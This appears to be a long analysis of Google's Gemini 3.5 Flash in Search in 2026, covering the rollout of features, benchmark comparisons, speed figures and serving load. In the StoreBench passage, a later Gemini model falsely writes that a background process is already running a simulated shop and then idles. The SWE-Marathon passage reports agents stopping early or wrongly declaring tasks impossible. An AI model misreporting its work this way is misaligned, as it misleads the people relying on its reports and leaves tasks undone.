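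*9 demos of Gemini Omni and Gemini 3.5 in action* (Thompson, 2026), a Google blog post, credits the information agents to the model's "agentic coding capabilities". Coding is less obviously relevant to these agents than to generated interfaces, because watching for cheap flights doesn't require a new program. It requires searching repeatedly, comparing the results with earlier ones and deciding whether they meet the user's conditions. Google tends to mention such agent skills together with coding.

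### Which of the promised features arrived?

Google released most of what it had promised for Search in the summer of 2026, though often to fewer people at first than the announcement suggested.

| Feature | Promise in May 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Information agents | Summer, for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers first | Ultra subscribers got them from 12 June, Pro subscribers later. A rollout to everyone began on 28 September. |
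| Generated interfaces | Summer, for everyone, free | By 19 August they were available in AI Mode worldwide, but only in English. A rollout in AI Overviews had begun. |
| More kinds of booking | Summer, for everyone in the United States | Google listed local experiences and services as available by late November. |
| Mini apps | "Coming months", for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States first | Google's overview of new Search features in late November didn't include them. |

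The information agents came early, but only to Ultra subscribers at first. 9to5Google's *Google AI Mode starts rolling out Search agents* (2026) reported this rollout, and Search Engine Journal pointed out that Google had promised the agents to Pro subscribers too. Ultra was the more expensive subscription, with a $100 plan that Google had introduced in May. *Google Rolls Out Monitoring Capabilities In AI Mode To All* (Schwartz, 2026) reported the wider release in September. By then Pro subscribers also had the feature, which Google was calling "monitoring". Alerts arrived through the Google app, and the agents could check a shopping database of more than 60 billion products.

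The generated interfaces arrived on time for English speakers. *5 new ways to level up your learning with Search* (Verma, 2026) announced them for the new school year, using an interactive pH scale as an example. A user could search for the scale, see a visual in an AI Overview and then ask AI Mode to plot citrus fruits on it. People who used AI Mode in other languages were still waiting, despite the promise of a free release for everyone. The feature was less new to users in the United States, who could already get generated layouts by choosing Gemini 3 Pro from the menu, as Gadget Hacks noted before the summer release.

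The booking promise is harder to assess because part of it was already in place. In May, Google named pet care as one of the areas in which it would phone businesses for users, but it had begun offering calls to pet groomers across the United States in July 2025. Google's overview of Search from late November 2026 confirms that the additional kinds of booking were available but doesn't give a release date.

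Google planned mini apps, generated interfaces that the user could keep, such as a fitness tracker that draws on reviews, maps and the weather, or a tool for planning a wedding. They would have made the heaviest use of the model's coding ability, since a tool used for weeks has to store information and keep working. Google gave no firm date for them and probably didn't launch them while 3.5 Flash was the default. According to Gadget Hacks, users in the United States could already build simple tools and dashboards in Canvas, a workspace in AI Mode.

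## Does the model perform at the frontier, as Google says?

Gemini 3.5 Flash was close to the frontier when Google released it in May 2026. It led on some tests of agent work and ranked between fifth and tenth on broader measures, but its coding results were mixed. Google showed the model completing long tasks but didn't publish how often it succeeded.

### What Google claimed

Reid claimed "sustained frontier performance for agents and coding". In May 2026, the frontier consisted mainly of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's own Gemini 3.1 Pro. "Frontier performance" could mean matching the best of these models or just performing at a similar level to the group. Google seems to have meant the second, since its launch post described intelligence that "rivals large flagship models on multiple dimensions". The claim also covers only agents and coding, not general knowledge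 or abstract reasoning.

"Sustained" probably refers to long tasks. In the same post, Google wrote that the model could carry out multi-step work under supervision "while sustaining frontier performance", and its developer page recommends the model for "long-horizon tasks". Such tasks have many steps that depend on each other, such as moving an old program to a new framework. Good results on short tasks don't guarantee good results on long ones, because small error rates add up. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100).

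### The model card's results

The table shows most of the comparison in Google DeepMind's model card. It leaves out Gemini 3 Flash, which scored lower than 3.5 Flash in every row, and Anthropic's mid-tier Claude Sonnet 4.6. The second column comes from Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026).

| Test | Who tested 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
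| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | Google | 76.2% | 70.3% | 66.1% | 78.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changing existing software) | Google | 55.1% | 54.2% | 64.3% | 58.6% |
| MCP Atlas (tool use) | Scale AI | 83.6% | 78.2% | 79.1% | 75.3% |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | The test's authors | 56.5% | – | – | 55.6% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | Google | 78.4% | 76.2% | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| Finance Agent v2 (financial analysis) | Vals AI | 57.9% | 43.0% | 51.5% | 51.8% |
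| GDPval-AA (professional work, Elo score) | Artificial Analysis | 1656 | 1314 | 1753 | 1769 |
| CharXiv (reading charts) | Google | 84.2% | 83.3% | 82.1% | 84.1% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | Google | 83.6% | 80.5% | 75.2% | 81.2% |
| Blueprint-Bench 2 (spatial reasoning) | Andon Labs | 33.6% | 26.5% | 24.5% | 36.2% |
| MRCR v2, 128,000 tokens (finding passages) | Google | 77.3% | 84.9% | 59.3% | 94.8% |
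| MRCR v2, 1 million tokens | Google | 26.6% | 26.3% | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | Google | 40.2% | 44.4% | 46.9% | 41.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | ARC Prize | 72.1% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 84.6% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on 10 of the 13 benchmark rows with scores for both. In *5 Takeaways from Google I/O 2026*, Google called this "almost all benchmarks", which is a little generous, especially since three of the ten leads were smaller than one percentage point. The model trailed on Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI-2 and the 128,000-token test, none of which involves agent work or coding.

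Gemini 3.5 Flash also beat Claude Opus 4.7 on 8 of 12 rows, but GPT-5.5 on only 5 of 13. In the first seven rows, which cover agents and coding, it beat 3.1 Pro on all 6 comparable rows, Opus 4.7 on 4 of 6 and GPT-5.5 on 3 of 7. These results support "frontier performance" in the looser sense.

Google did its own testing of the model on eight of the 14 rows, including both coding tests. 3.5 Flash led 3.1 Pro on six of those eight rows and on four of the five comparable rows with outside testers, so Google's role as tester doesn't seem to have decided the comparison. For competing models, Google mostly used scores their makers had published, so test conditions may have differed.

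### What the main tests ask

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks in areas such as software engineering, system administration and security. An agent types commands to complete each task, and automated tests check the result. The lead of 5.9 points over 3.1 Pro amounts to about five tasks. All the models in that row used the same harness, Terminus 2, which makes the comparison relatively fair.

SWE-Bench Pro tests agents on changing existing software, which programmers do more often than writing a program from scratch. Google ran its own models five times each in an internal version of Antigravity, the harness it had tuned 3.5 Flash for. Even so, 3.5 Flash beat 3.1 Pro by only 0.9 points and scored 9.2 points below Opus 4.7.

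MCP Atlas tests models on tasks that require several steps and tools, connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside software and data. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest score of any model on the card. The result came from the leaderboard of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models.

GDPval-AA uses tasks that OpenAI developed with experienced professionals in 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gives each model web access and a command line and has it produce documents, slides or spreadsheets. The firm's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives the example of a stage plan for a touring band, in which the model has to draw every microphone, amplifier and loudspeaker in the right place, number the inputs and outputs, and fit it all on one page. Submissions are then compared blind in pairs,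 and the firm calculates Elo scores from the results.

### Turning Elo scores into odds

The gap between two Elo scores gives the expected share of comparisons that each model wins:

expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

The gap is the opponent's score minus Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, it is 1314 − 1656 = −342, and the formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + 0.14) = 0.88. The next table applies the formula to other models. The scores are from the model card, except Claude Opus 4.8's, which is from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* of 3 June.

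| Opponent | Opponent's score | Comparisons 3.5 Flash should win |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1204 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1314 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1676 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1753 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1769 | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1890 | 21% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored much higher than Google's earlier models. It would still have lost about two in three comparisons with the best competitors, and Anthropic extended its lead with Opus 4.8 that same month. The scores have error margins of about 30 points either way. Within those margins, 3.5 Flash would be expected to win between 27% and 43% of comparisons with GPT-5.5, so it was probably the weaker model.

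A revised test in June was less favourable to Gemini 3.5 Flash. It used a rotating panel of AI models as judges and let agents take up to 250 turns instead of 100 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-5.5 scored 1531. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1349, calculated by subtracting its successor's gain from the successor's score in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026). If the usual Elo formula applies to the new scale, 3.5 Flash would win about 26% of comparisons with GPT-5.5.

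### Where independent testers ranked it

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then combined ten tests of agent work, coding, science and knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) places it nine points above Gemini 3 Flash and slightly above xAI's Grok 4.3 (53) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (52). The firm attributed the gain over Gemini 3 Flash mainly to better agent work and fewer wrong guesses on a knowledge test. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. According to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked fifth or seventh, depending on how one counts thinking levels of the same model.

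In June, Artificial Analysis gave agent work more weight in the index. Under the new weighting, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which hadn't changed, scored 50. That put it ahead of the older Gemini 3.1 Pro at 46 but behind GPT-5.5 at 55 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 56.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. 3.5 Flash scored 155 points, one fewer than 3.1 Pro, and ranked ninth of 188 models at release. The two Google models score closer together here than on GDPval-AA because this index covers a wider range of skills.

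Arena ranks models by votes from people who compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. On 24 May, 3.5 Flash ranked ninth for text and tenth for web development, and Anthropic models held the top three places on both lists. The votes measure which answer people prefer, so style can count as well as correctness. They still reflect an ordinary user's view more closely than a test of command-line work does.

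### Why the coding results disagree

Google called 3.5 Flash "our strongest agentic and coding model yet". But it scored 45 on Artificial Analysis' Coding Index, ten points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash follows Anthropic and OpenAI*. GPT-5.5 scored 59 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 53. Google's claim compares 3.5 Flash only with other Google models, so the competitors' scores don't contradict it, but 3.1 Pro's higher score does need an explanation.

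The choice of tests probably explains most of the difference between the Coding Index and Google's results. The index combined Terminal-Bench Hard, an older set of command-line tasks, with SciCode, which has 288 small programming problems from 16 scientific fields. Dataconomy, a technology news site, lists 3.5 Flash's scores as 40.9% and 53.1%, respectively. The index appears to count the first test twice, since (2 × 40.9 + 53.1) ÷ 3 = 45.0. Google instead reported Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Bench Pro. A model can get better at changing existing software and still be worse at programming a physics calculation.

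Gemini 3.5 Flash also scored 76.2% on one version of Terminal-Bench and 40.9% on the other, so its "Terminal-Bench score" means little without the version. Google's choice of version 2.1 was reasonable because that version has corrected instructions and test environments, and Artificial Analysis itself switched to it in June.

Other testers' results are mixed. On SWE-bench Verified, another test of repairing real software, Epoch AI measured 79% for 3.5 Flash and 76% for 3.1 Pro, which supports Google's claim. But 3.5 Flash ranked only 31st in the coding category of Arena's text ranking, although it was first in mathematics. Together, the results suggest that 3.5 Flash was about as good at coding as 3.1 Pro, better at some kinds of coding, and behind the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

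High scores on public tests also call for some caution, because developers can tune models for the tests and the answers can end up in training data. Mercor, a company that builds tests with professionals, made an extended version of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, scored 83.5% on the public version and 47.5% on Mercor's, while GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 85.4% to 45.8%. Harder tasks may explain part of the drop. Mercor lists no result for 3.5 Flash, whose 76.2% came from the public version.

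### Could it keep going through long tasks?

Google's most specific evidence for "sustained" was a demonstration in which two agents running 3.5 Flash used the AlphaZero research paper to code a playable game in six hours. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that taught itself board games. TechCrunch's *With Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google bets its next AI wave on agents* (2026) reports that Doshi said the model could work alone for several hours, pausing when it needed a decision or permission from a human. Google also named customers, such as the accounting software company Xero, which was using the model for work that lasts weeks. None of this shows how often the model failed or whether a competitor would have done better.

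The six hours are also weak evidence of how hard the task was, because a slow model could take six hours over something a fast one finishes in two. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, avoids this problem by measuring a task's length by the time a human expert needs. A model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* included Gemini 3.1 Pro from April, but had no figure for 3.5 Flash by early September.

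The best independent support comes from APEX-Agents, a test of long tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, in which an agent has to work with files and several applications. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Flash led the ranking in January with 24.0%. Mercor's *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards* reported 49.6% for the new model, about twice that score. Artificial Analysis ran its own version with 452 tasks and also ranked 3.5 Flash first, at 47.1% against 37.7% for GPT-5.5. This is frontier performance in the strict sense, although the model still failed more than half the time on its first attempt.

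Still longer software projects were harder for every model. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) set 20 tasks, such as building a working copy of the chat program Slack, that it estimated would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. Agents had two to ten hours and processed an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt. The paper tested 13 combinations of model and harness, including 3.5 Flash in Google's Gemini CLI, with five attempts per task. No combination completed more than 30%. Agents often checked their own work badly, stopped too early or declared a task impossible.

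Desai and colleagues also note that top agents finish most Terminal-Bench tasks within an hour. Google's main coding result therefore offers little evidence about tasks that take a full day.

On GDPval-AA, 3.5 Flash took an average of 49 turns per task, more than any other model tested, while 3.1 Pro took 23. A turn is one round of acting and reading the result. The extra turns may have helped 3.5 Flash check and improve its files, but they also made it more expensive to run.

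*StoreBench* (2026) tested seven models on running a simulated online shop for a year. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a later model than 3.5 Flash, was the only one to score lower over the year than on short tasks (0.496 against 0.552, on a scale up to 1). In four of nine attempts, it wrote that a background process was already running the shop, and then waited. In the other five, it did the work and averaged 0.799. The test used Anthropic's Claude Code harness, which may have disadvantaged a Google model, and 3.5 Flash might have behaved differently.

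### Do these tests measure answering searches?

None of the 14 rows in the model card measures AI Mode's ordinary job, which is to search, choose good sources and write a short, correct answer with suitable links within seconds. MCP Atlas comes closest to measuring how well the model chooses and calls tools. The model's weaker result at 128,000 tokens probably matters little, since ordinary searches involve far less text.

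Google has a more relevant test, DeepSearchQA, for questions that need extensive searching, but the model card doesn't include it. Epoch AI tested short factual questions with SimpleQA Verified, on which 3.5 Flash scored 66% and 3.1 Pro scored 74%. Retrieved pages supply many such facts in AI Mode, so the gap may be smaller there.

The thinking level is another uncertainty, because Artificial Analysis used the high level for its main results and AI Mode may not have. On GDPval-AA, the model scored 1659 at the medium level, about the same as at high, but only 1440 at minimal. At minimal, it would be expected to win only about 22% of comparisons with itself at high. Its minimal score was still well above Gemini 3 Flash's 1204, so AI Mode probably improved with the switch at any level, at least for complex work.

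A model can also perform differently inside a finished product. Artificial Analysis tested Gemini 3 Pro through Google's developer service, where it scored 1184, and in the chatbot that came with a Google AI Pro subscription, where it scored 972. The chatbot had its own instructions and tools, which may have suited these tasks less well. AI Mode also has its own instructions and tools. Most of its questions are much simpler than drawing a stage plan, so someone who asked for a museum's opening hours might not have noticed that the model had changed.

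### The frontier in December 2026

Gemini 3.5 Flash is now far from the frontier. The strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 models. The gap opened three weeks after Google's announcement, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. That model scored 60 on the June version of the Intelligence Index, ten points more than 3.5 Flash.

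By November, 3.5 Flash had fallen from ninth to 44th on Epoch AI's index, tied with eight other models. Its score was still 155, while the best model had 173. The gap is clearest in mathematics. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 27% of the research-level problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, and the best model has now solved all of them.

3.5 Flash appears to have held up much better on Artificial Analysis' version of APEX-Agents, probably because of which models the firm has tested. The *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* still had it second in November, behind Alibaba's Qwen4 Max, which scored 59.1%. In Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, Gemini 4 Neon leads in consulting with 95.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon leads in investment banking with 86.9%. Both scores are far above the 49.6% overall that put 3.5 Flash first in May.

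The Intelligence Index can't show the change directly. Google DeepMind lists a score of 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 3.5 Flash scored 55 at launch, but the two scores are on different scales. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that version 5 of the index uses new or revised versions of every test.

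## How much faster is it?

At release, Gemini 3.5 Flash generated text about four times as fast as the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and about 70% faster than Gemini 3 Flash, which it replaced in AI Mode. It also finished complete answers sooner, but that speedup was often smaller because the model could spend several seconds reasoning before showing any text.

### What Google claimed

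Google said in its launch post that the model was "4 times faster than other frontier models" in output tokens per second, and Pichai repeated this in the opening speech. Neither named the other models. The claim covers only how fast a model writes once it has begun.

The launch documents contain no speed test by Google. Google DeepMind's model card lists no speed results, and Google's account of its evaluation methods doesn't mention speed. The launch post instead cited Artificial Analysis, which plots models by intelligence and speed. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Is Here, Google's Strongest Agentic & Coding Model Yet* (Upadhyay, 2026) gives Artificial Analysis's measurements from 13 May, six days before the launch. Appwrite, a company that makes tools for app developers, quoted slightly later measurements from the same firm in its review, *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026).

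| Model | Tokens per second, 13 May | Lead of 3.5 Flash | Tokens per second, soon after launch | Lead of 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 289 | – | 278 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 135 | 2.1 times | 123 | 2.3 times |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 4.1 times | 65 | 4.3 times |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67 | 4.3 times | 50 | 5.6 times |

The claim holds against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are probably the models Google had in mind. But it doesn't hold against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model Google's post used to compare quality, because 3.5 Flash was only a little more than twice as fast.

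Google also claimed a twelvefold speedup for a special version of the model in Antigravity. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, said this version had "the same quality", according to VentureBeat's *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash can slash enterprise AI costs*. Pichai and Dean were more cautious about the speed, with Pichai telling reporters "maybe 12x" and Dean writing "up to 12x faster" in a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Looks Good For How Fast It Is*.

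Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in *Gemini 3.5 Flash is amazing!* that the special version ran at 800 tokens per second. Dividing 800 by 12 gives about 67, the speed of Claude Opus 4.7 on 13 May, so the comparison seems to be with competitors again. mcp.directory's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Explained* (2026) interpreted the twelvefold figure as a comparison with the model's own normal speed, but that would be about 3,400 tokens per second. The special version was nearly three times as fast as the normal one. The same article quotes Kilpatrick as saying that the special version ran on new TPUs and was available "for a limited time". Google announced it only for Antigravity, so the twelvefold figure probably never applied to AI Mode.

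### Why the measurements differ

Published speeds for 3.5 Flash range from 45 to 289 tokens per second. The lowest come from small tests by two developers, Batra (2026) in *Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini Omni* and Joe (2026) in *Gemini 3.5 Flash vs Gemini 3 Flash vs Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*. The later Artificial Analysis figure is from its German-language page *Gemini 3.5 Flash (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*.

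| Source | Date (2026) | Thinking level | Tokens per second | Includes the wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upadhyay, from Artificial Analysis | 13 May | Not given | 289 | No |
| Artificial Analysis | Before release | High | Over 280 | No |
| *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* | Late May | Not given | 204 | Not stated |
| Artificial Analysis | By September | High | 219 | No |
| Joe | 19 May | Thinking off | 155 | Yes |
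| Batra | 20 May | Minimal | 122 | Yes |
| Batra | 20 May | Medium | 45 | Yes |

The test date probably explains most of the fall from over 280 tokens per second to between 204 and 219. Artificial Analysis first tested the model before the public could use it, when few other people were sending it requests. The firm notes that speed can change with infrastructure, load balancing and updates. A change of provider can't be the reason, because the firm found that only Google served the model. At 204 tokens per second, 3.5 Flash would have been about three times as fast as GPT-5.5 was in May. Competitors' speeds also changed, though, including that of Claude Opus 4.7.

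The two developers instead divided the visible text by the whole time from request to finished reply, including the wait. In Batra's test at the medium level, the model took 9.77 seconds to produce an essay of 443 tokens, or 45 per second. But it also wrote 1,616 thinking tokens in that time. Counting those, it wrote 2,059 tokens at 211 per second, close to the later Artificial Analysis figure.

Before release, Artificial Analysis measured 3.5 Flash as 70% faster than Gemini 3 Flash, which implies a speed of about 165 tokens per second for the older model. Joe found a smaller advantage of 40%, with the wait included. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Flash Preview* later listed the older model at 199 tokens per second. Compared with 3.5 Flash's own later speed, that would make the newer model only about 10% faster. The two later figures may come from different weeks, and the older model may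 have sped up because its users had moved to the newer one.

### The wait before the first word

Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first token of the reply. Because the model generates thinking tokens before its answer, Artificial Analysis measures the time to the first token of the *answer*.

On this measure, 3.5 Flash looks slow. Dataconomy, which republished Artificial Analysis' launch data, gives a wait of 18.55 seconds, compared with a median of 2.70 seconds for reasoning models at a similar price. The same page also lists 14.17 seconds, apparently from another measurement. A later Artificial Analysis page gives 20.21 seconds at the high thinking level. A wait of 15 to 20 seconds therefore seems right for that level, even though the model was one of the fastest at generating text.

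Most of the wait before text appears is thinking time. When Batra sent the essay request again, text began to appear after 1.20 seconds at the minimal thinking level and 5.65 seconds at medium. If startup took 1.2 seconds of the 18.55-second wait that Dataconomy lists, about 17 seconds were left for thinking. At 284 tokens per second, the speed Dataconomy lists with that wait, this is enough for about 4,900 thinking tokens.

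The older model, Gemini 3 Flash, also took longer to begin its answer with thinking turned on. Without thinking, it began after 0.75 seconds. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Flash Preview (Reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 4.25 seconds with thinking. Comparing the two models' times doesn't prove that 3.5 Flash thought longer, because the firm now averages single requests with agent work that takes several turns.

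Reading the input adds little to the wait, because a model can process many input tokens at once but normally has to write its output one token at a time. Batra gave 3.5 Flash a text of 524,000 tokens and asked for a code hidden in it. At the minimal level, the model answered correctly in 5.11 seconds. Even if it spent all that time reading, it read about 100,000 tokens per second. At that rate, the 20,000 tokens of the example question would take about 0.2 seconds.

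Batra also asked for a short program that lists the numbers in a grid in spiral order, once at each thinking level:

| Thinking level | Thinking tokens | Seconds to finished program | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0 | 1.99 | 6 of 6 |
| Low | 408 | 4.11 | 6 of 6 |
| Medium | 1,241 | 7.29 | 6 of 6 |
| High | 2,192 | 11.44 | 6 of 6 |

The high level took almost six times as long as minimal and did no better on this task. On a second program, the medium level took 8.43 seconds and failed one of five tests, while minimal passed them all in 1.98 seconds. Each level was run only once, so the failure may be chance. The slowdown is clearer, at roughly four to five seconds per thousand thinking tokens. The extra time may still be worthwhile on harder tasks, since the model scored much better on GDPval-AA at medium than at minimal.

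### How long whole tasks took

The time a model takes to finish a task depends on its output speed, how many tokens it writes, how often it uses tools and how long those tools take. In July, Artificial Analysis reported that 3.5 Flash averaged 2.7 minutes per task on its Intelligence Index. Gemini 3.6 Flash then halved that time. Many of those tasks involve agent work with repeated tool use, so they take much longer than a search question would.

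How much time a faster model saves also depends on how many tokens it writes. According to Appwrite's review, 3.5 Flash wrote 73 million tokens over the whole index, which would take 73 hours of continuous writing at 278 tokens per second. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 57 million, which would take 129 hours at its own speed. So 3.5 Flash is 2.3 times as fast as 3.1 Pro in tokens per second, but 1.8 times as fast in total writing time. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 110 million tokens, so 3.5 Flash's lead over it grows from 5.6 times to more than eight times.

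Appwrite also timed complete runs of its own test, which has 191 questions about the company's software. The models answered the questions twice, once with documentation in their input and once without it.

| Model | Minutes with documentation | Minutes without |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53 | 25 |

3.5 Flash finished first in both comparisons, but only by a factor of 1.7 to 2.7. Many of the questions were multiple choice, and output speed helps less when the answer is short.

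One of Batra's tests, which is closer to what AI Mode does, had the model look up employees in a small database and add up the engineers' salaries. 3.5 Flash took 4.88 seconds at the medium level and 3.05 at minimal, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took 9.34. At medium, 3.5 Flash was again about twice as fast as 3.1 Pro. All three configurations made six tool calls and found the right total.

Users' impressions varied with the kind of work. Among the reactions that Mowshowitz collected, one person said that dozens of personal tools, which needed only a few calls to the model, had become much faster. Another found that the speed hardly mattered because the model made so many unnecessary tool calls. That complaint is consistent with GDPval-AA, where the model needed 49 turns per task.

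### The example question

In the example question, the model writes 1,500 thinking tokens and 500 answer tokens. The writing time is the number of tokens divided by the output speed:

2,000 ÷ 280 = 7.1 seconds

The next table repeats this for other speeds. It leaves out search, network and reading time, so real answers would take longer.

| Output speed | Thinking finished, answer begins | Answer complete | Answer complete without thinking |
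|---|---|---|---|
| 280 tokens per second (3.5 Flash before release) | 5.4 s | 7.1 s | 1.8 s |
| 204 (3.5 Flash, late May) | 7.4 s | 9.8 s | 2.5 s |
| 165 (Gemini 3 Flash, implied) | 9.1 s | 12.1 s | 3.0 s |
| 70 (about the speed of GPT-5.5) | 21.4 s | 28.6 s | 7.1 s |

A model that generates 70 tokens per second without thinking tokens finishes in 7.1 seconds, the same time as 3.5 Flash with thinking. Leaving out 1,500 thinking tokens saves as much time here as making the model four times faster.

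At the high level, the wait would be much longer. Artificial Analysis later reported 20.21 seconds to the first answer token and 219 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer would take about 22.5 seconds. Google would have had little reason to use that level for ordinary searches.

### What would a searcher notice?

AI Mode users in May 2026 would not have noticed a fourfold change, because the previous default was Gemini 3 Flash, not GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. If both Flash models thought for 1,500 tokens, the answer to the example question would have finished about five seconds sooner at the speeds measured before release, and about two seconds sooner at 204 tokens per second. If Google also raised the thinking level when it switched models, the answer could have taken longer than before.

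Searchers would have noticed the difference mainly as a shorter wait before the answer appeared, because a faster model finishes thinking sooner. At 280 tokens per second, a model writes about 210 English words per second, and at 70 it writes about 50. People read only a few words per second, so they can't keep up with either model as long as AI Mode shows the text while the model is writing it.

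Engadget's *Google shoves more AI into Search* (2026) reported that Google said the new model offered "faster inferencing" in Search. But the launch post and Pichai's speech give no response time for AI Mode, and all the tests above used Google's service for developers. Pichai said 27 years of work on Search had taught Google that "latency matters", which fits Doshi's remark that Search users weren't willing to wait.

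A faster model can't shorten the time that searches and other tools take. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Gemini 3.5 Flash Looks Good For How Fast It Is* reported waiting about 30 seconds for an AI Overview when searching Google for an uncommon grade of steel, after what seemed to be many tool calls. The overview contained the links the commenter needed, but they remembered the old Google finding them in milliseconds. The 30 seconds is one person's estimate, and AI Overviews had a separate default model from AI Mode.

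## What does it take to serve such a model to a billion users?

If each of AI Mode's billion monthly users asked the example question once a day, Google would have to answer about 11,600 questions a second. To do that at the speed of Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google would probably have to split the model across several chips and have each group of chips generate many answers at once.

### How large is the load?

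The estimate takes five steps:

- 1 billion questions ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day = about 11,600 questions a second
- 11,600 × 20,000 tokens read = about 230 million tokens read a second
- 11,600 × 2,000 tokens written = about 23 million tokens written a second
- 11,600 × 7.14 seconds per answer (at 280 tokens a second) = about 83,000 answers in progress at once
- 1 billion × 22,000 tokens × 30 days = 660 trillion tokens a month

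Pichai said in May 2026 that Google's products together processed over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, so this estimate would be about a fifth of the total. It would also be more than the 480 trillion that all of Google processed monthly a year earlier. Pichai gave no figure for Search, but he said that developers used Google's models to process 19 billion tokens a minute, or about 820 trillion a month, and that Google's own developer tools used more than 3 trillion a day, or 90 trillion a month. If those two don't overlap, about 2.3 quadrillion remain for everything else, including AI Overviews, the Gemini app and AI Mode. The estimate would fit within that, but it would be a large share for a service that most people seem to have used only occasionally.

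The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Tokens written per second | Answers in progress | Tokens per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example question, a billion times a day | 23 million | 83,000 | 660 trillion |
| No thinking tokens | 5.8 million | 21,000 | 615 trillion |
| 5,000 tokens read instead of 20,000 | 23 million | 83,000 | 210 trillion |
| 50,000 tokens read | 23 million | 83,000 | 1,560 trillion |
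| Output speed of 204 tokens per second | 23 million | 113,000 | 660 trillion |
| 75 million questions a day | 1.7 million | 6,200 | 50 trillion |

The monthly token total depends mostly on how much text is retrieved, but thinking largely determines how many answers are in progress at once. A company that reports only its token total therefore reveals little about how many chips it needs to write answers.

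The last row assumes that each of the 75 million daily users PPC Land reported for February asks one question a day. The load in May was probably closer to this row than to a billion questions a day, unless the typical daily user asked many questions. But queries had been doubling every quarter, so Google had to plan for growth.

Google also has to plan for busy hours. If peak traffic were twice the average, 166,000 answers would be in progress at once. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google keeps spare machines ready for sudden demand and for failures. Google also moves models between machines as demand changes, so chips spend less time idle.

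### Reading the question and writing the answer

Inference has two phases. The model first processes the whole input (prefill), then writes the output one token at a time (decode). Arithmetic usually limits prefill and memory limits decode, as Ma and Patterson (2026) of Google explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*.

The made-up mixture of experts from earlier has 220 billion parameters and uses 30 billion of them for each token. A model does roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses, a multiplication and an addition. Leaving out part of the work of attention, reading 20,000 tokens takes 2 × 30 billion × 20,000 = 1,200 trillion operations, and writing 2,000 tokens takes 120 trillion. Writing needs a tenth of the arithmetic, but in the example it takes 7.1 seconds, while reading takes about 0.2 seconds.

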